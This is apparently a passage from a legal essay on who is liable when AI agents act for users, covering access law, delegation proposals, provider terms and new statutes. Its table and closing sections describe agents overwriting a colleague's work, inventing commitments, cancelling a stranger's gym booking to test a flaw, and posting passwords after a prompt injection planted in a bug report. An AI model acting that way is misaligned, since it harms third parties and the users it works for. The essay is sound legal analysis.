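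For now, a company that supplies an agent like Comet probably doesn't violate the CFAA in the western states when a user uses the agent to access their own account. The user may still be breaking a contract, and the site can close the account.

### Whether sites should have to admit agents

Two papers from July argue that the law should give users more rights. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) reason that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own because it only exercises the user's. If Maya may buy a book on a website, there should be a strong presumption that her authenticated agent may buy it for her. The agent would declare its purpose and whom it works for. The site would publish its policy on agents and restrict them only to prevent concrete harm, using the least restrictive means that work.

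In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue that giving either sites or users full control over agents creates economic problems. Suppose Maya spends weeks setting up an agent to handle her orders at one shop. The shop can then threaten to block the agent unless it is paid a fee. Users and developers who expect this will invest less from the start. If users had full control instead, the agent's maker would bear only part of the harm the agent caused to the site and its other customers, and so would spend too little on safety.

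Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification. An agent that meets standards for authorization, security and auditing would get protected access, and a site could still refuse any agent that doesn't. Their simulations support this arrangement, but they chose the numbers in them for illustration. They also concede that platform control may work better where the main concern is other people's private data, as on a social network.

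Amazon says businesses should decide whether to deal with such agents. When it blocked Muse in September, its spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's wish not to take part. According to Constantin, Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalized parts of the shop. Meta, which had declined to remove Amazon from the service, has said that Muse can't see users' passwords.

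The delivery comparison only partly fits. A delivery app lists a restaurant's food as part of its own business, while Muse uses the customer's existing Amazon account. The complaint about personalization is also a weak reason for a ban, since a customer who ignores Amazon's recommendations does nothing wrong. The complaints about credentials and concealment are stronger, and both papers largely accept them. Pattison and colleagues' proposal would not protect an agent that hides what it is, and Zhang and Xu's would not protect an uncertified one. So even if lawmakers adopted either proposal, it might not help Comet or Muse as Amazon describes them.

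Another weakness of the delegation principle is that some entitlements are personal. Maya's gym membership lets her use the pool, but she can't send a friend in her place, and a student can't send someone else to an exam. A shop's checkout doesn't seem personal in this way, but a dating profile does. A place on a waitlist may also be personal if the rules are meant to share out scarce spots among people who each have to check for themselves.

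### Providers' terms and new laws

Providers' terms put most of the risk on users. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 made users responsible for the actions Claude took in response to their inputs. OpenAI's terms that year capped its liability at $100 or twelve months' payments, whichever was higher. OpenClaw's open-source license, like most such licenses, disclaims liability altogether. These terms affect what Maya can recover from the provider, but they don't take away the claims of a gym member or customer who never agreed to them.

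Since January, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense in a lawsuit, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to users like Maya as well as developers like Anthropic. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or couldn't have foreseen the harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not purely financial losses or open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

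The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In early December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Liability would depend largely on whose intentions count. If an agent pesters a restaurant all day, the developer didn't intend that, but the user may have told the agent to keep trying.

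### Four acts

The table sets out what each view implies for four acts.

| Act | Agent as instrument | Agent as representative | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit that overwrote Daniel's work | Maya's act | Hers if her instruction covered a push to the main version | Some, if the harness should have stopped a destructive push |
| A promise sent at night | Maya's promise | Hers if she authorized it, or led the recipient to think so | Little, unless the agent tends to invent commitments |
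| The canceled gym place | Bird's act | Outside any authority he could give | Considerable, since the model chose to test the flaw on a real person |
| A file leaked after prompt injection | Maya's act, or the attacker's | Outside her authority | Considerable, if safer designs were available |

The law has little to settle between the two colleagues over the commit, because their employer normally bears the loss and answers to customers for faulty code, as it would for any other employee's work. Within the team, Maya can fairly say she never decided to overwrite anything, but she can answer for leaving an agent running overnight with a saved approval for every push, even if her instruction didn't cover the push it made.

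If Maya's agent promises her colleague Daniel a report by Friday, most courts wouldn't treat that casual exchange as a contract. But US courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone relied on, if the person who made it should have expected the reliance. It is doubtful that Maya should have expected Daniel to rely on a promise she didn't know about.

A customer is in a stronger position. If the agent accepts a customer's order at a 20 percent discount that Maya never approved, the acceptance is probably hers under UETA. Agency law would often lead to the same result, because the customer couldn't have known about her private limits. Robb might have faced this problem if a buyer had accepted the price Muse suggested, which was $100 below his minimum. Under the UNCITRAL text, Maya could avoid being bound only if the customer should have realized that she didn't expect the discount. A note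 that she hasn't read the message would help her show this, but it might also lead the customer to think that she lets the agent make deals.

Electronic contract law doesn't help the gym member who lost a place in the cancellation, because the member had no contract with Bird. If an Australian court followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Bird would be the person who accessed the booking system. But the main Australian offense of unauthorized access requires that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. Whether Bird intended it depends on exactly what he asked for, which is unclear from the news reports.

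In agency law, a person who learns of an unauthorized act and keeps the benefit can become responsible for it as if they had ordered it, which is called ratification. Bird told the agent to undo the cancellation, which counts against ratification. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun left it running for six days after its attack, and would find it harder to argue that they had not ratified what it did. The gym could have given the member the place back, and its software supplier could have added the missing check. Those remedies would have helped the member more than a lawsuit over one class.

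If a stranger plants an instruction in a bug report that gets Maya's agent to post her employer's passwords, the stranger is the main wrongdoer and has probably committed a crime. If the stranger had instead used her agent to place an order, the UNCITRAL text might allow a court to treat the stranger as the person who "uses the system for that purpose". But the stranger may never be found, so the employer will try to hold Maya and the developers responsible.

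Maya's liability would depend mainly on whether she was careless. Letting an agent read public bug reports while it has access to every password on the laptop may be careless, at least for a programmer who has read the warnings, though running an agent isn't careless in itself. OpenClaw's decision not to count most prompt injection as a bug wouldn't bind a court. In many US states, a person claiming a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. ZeroClaw's results in the *AutoRedClaw* tests are some evidence of such a design, but a defendant would point out that ZeroClaw did much worse with a second model.
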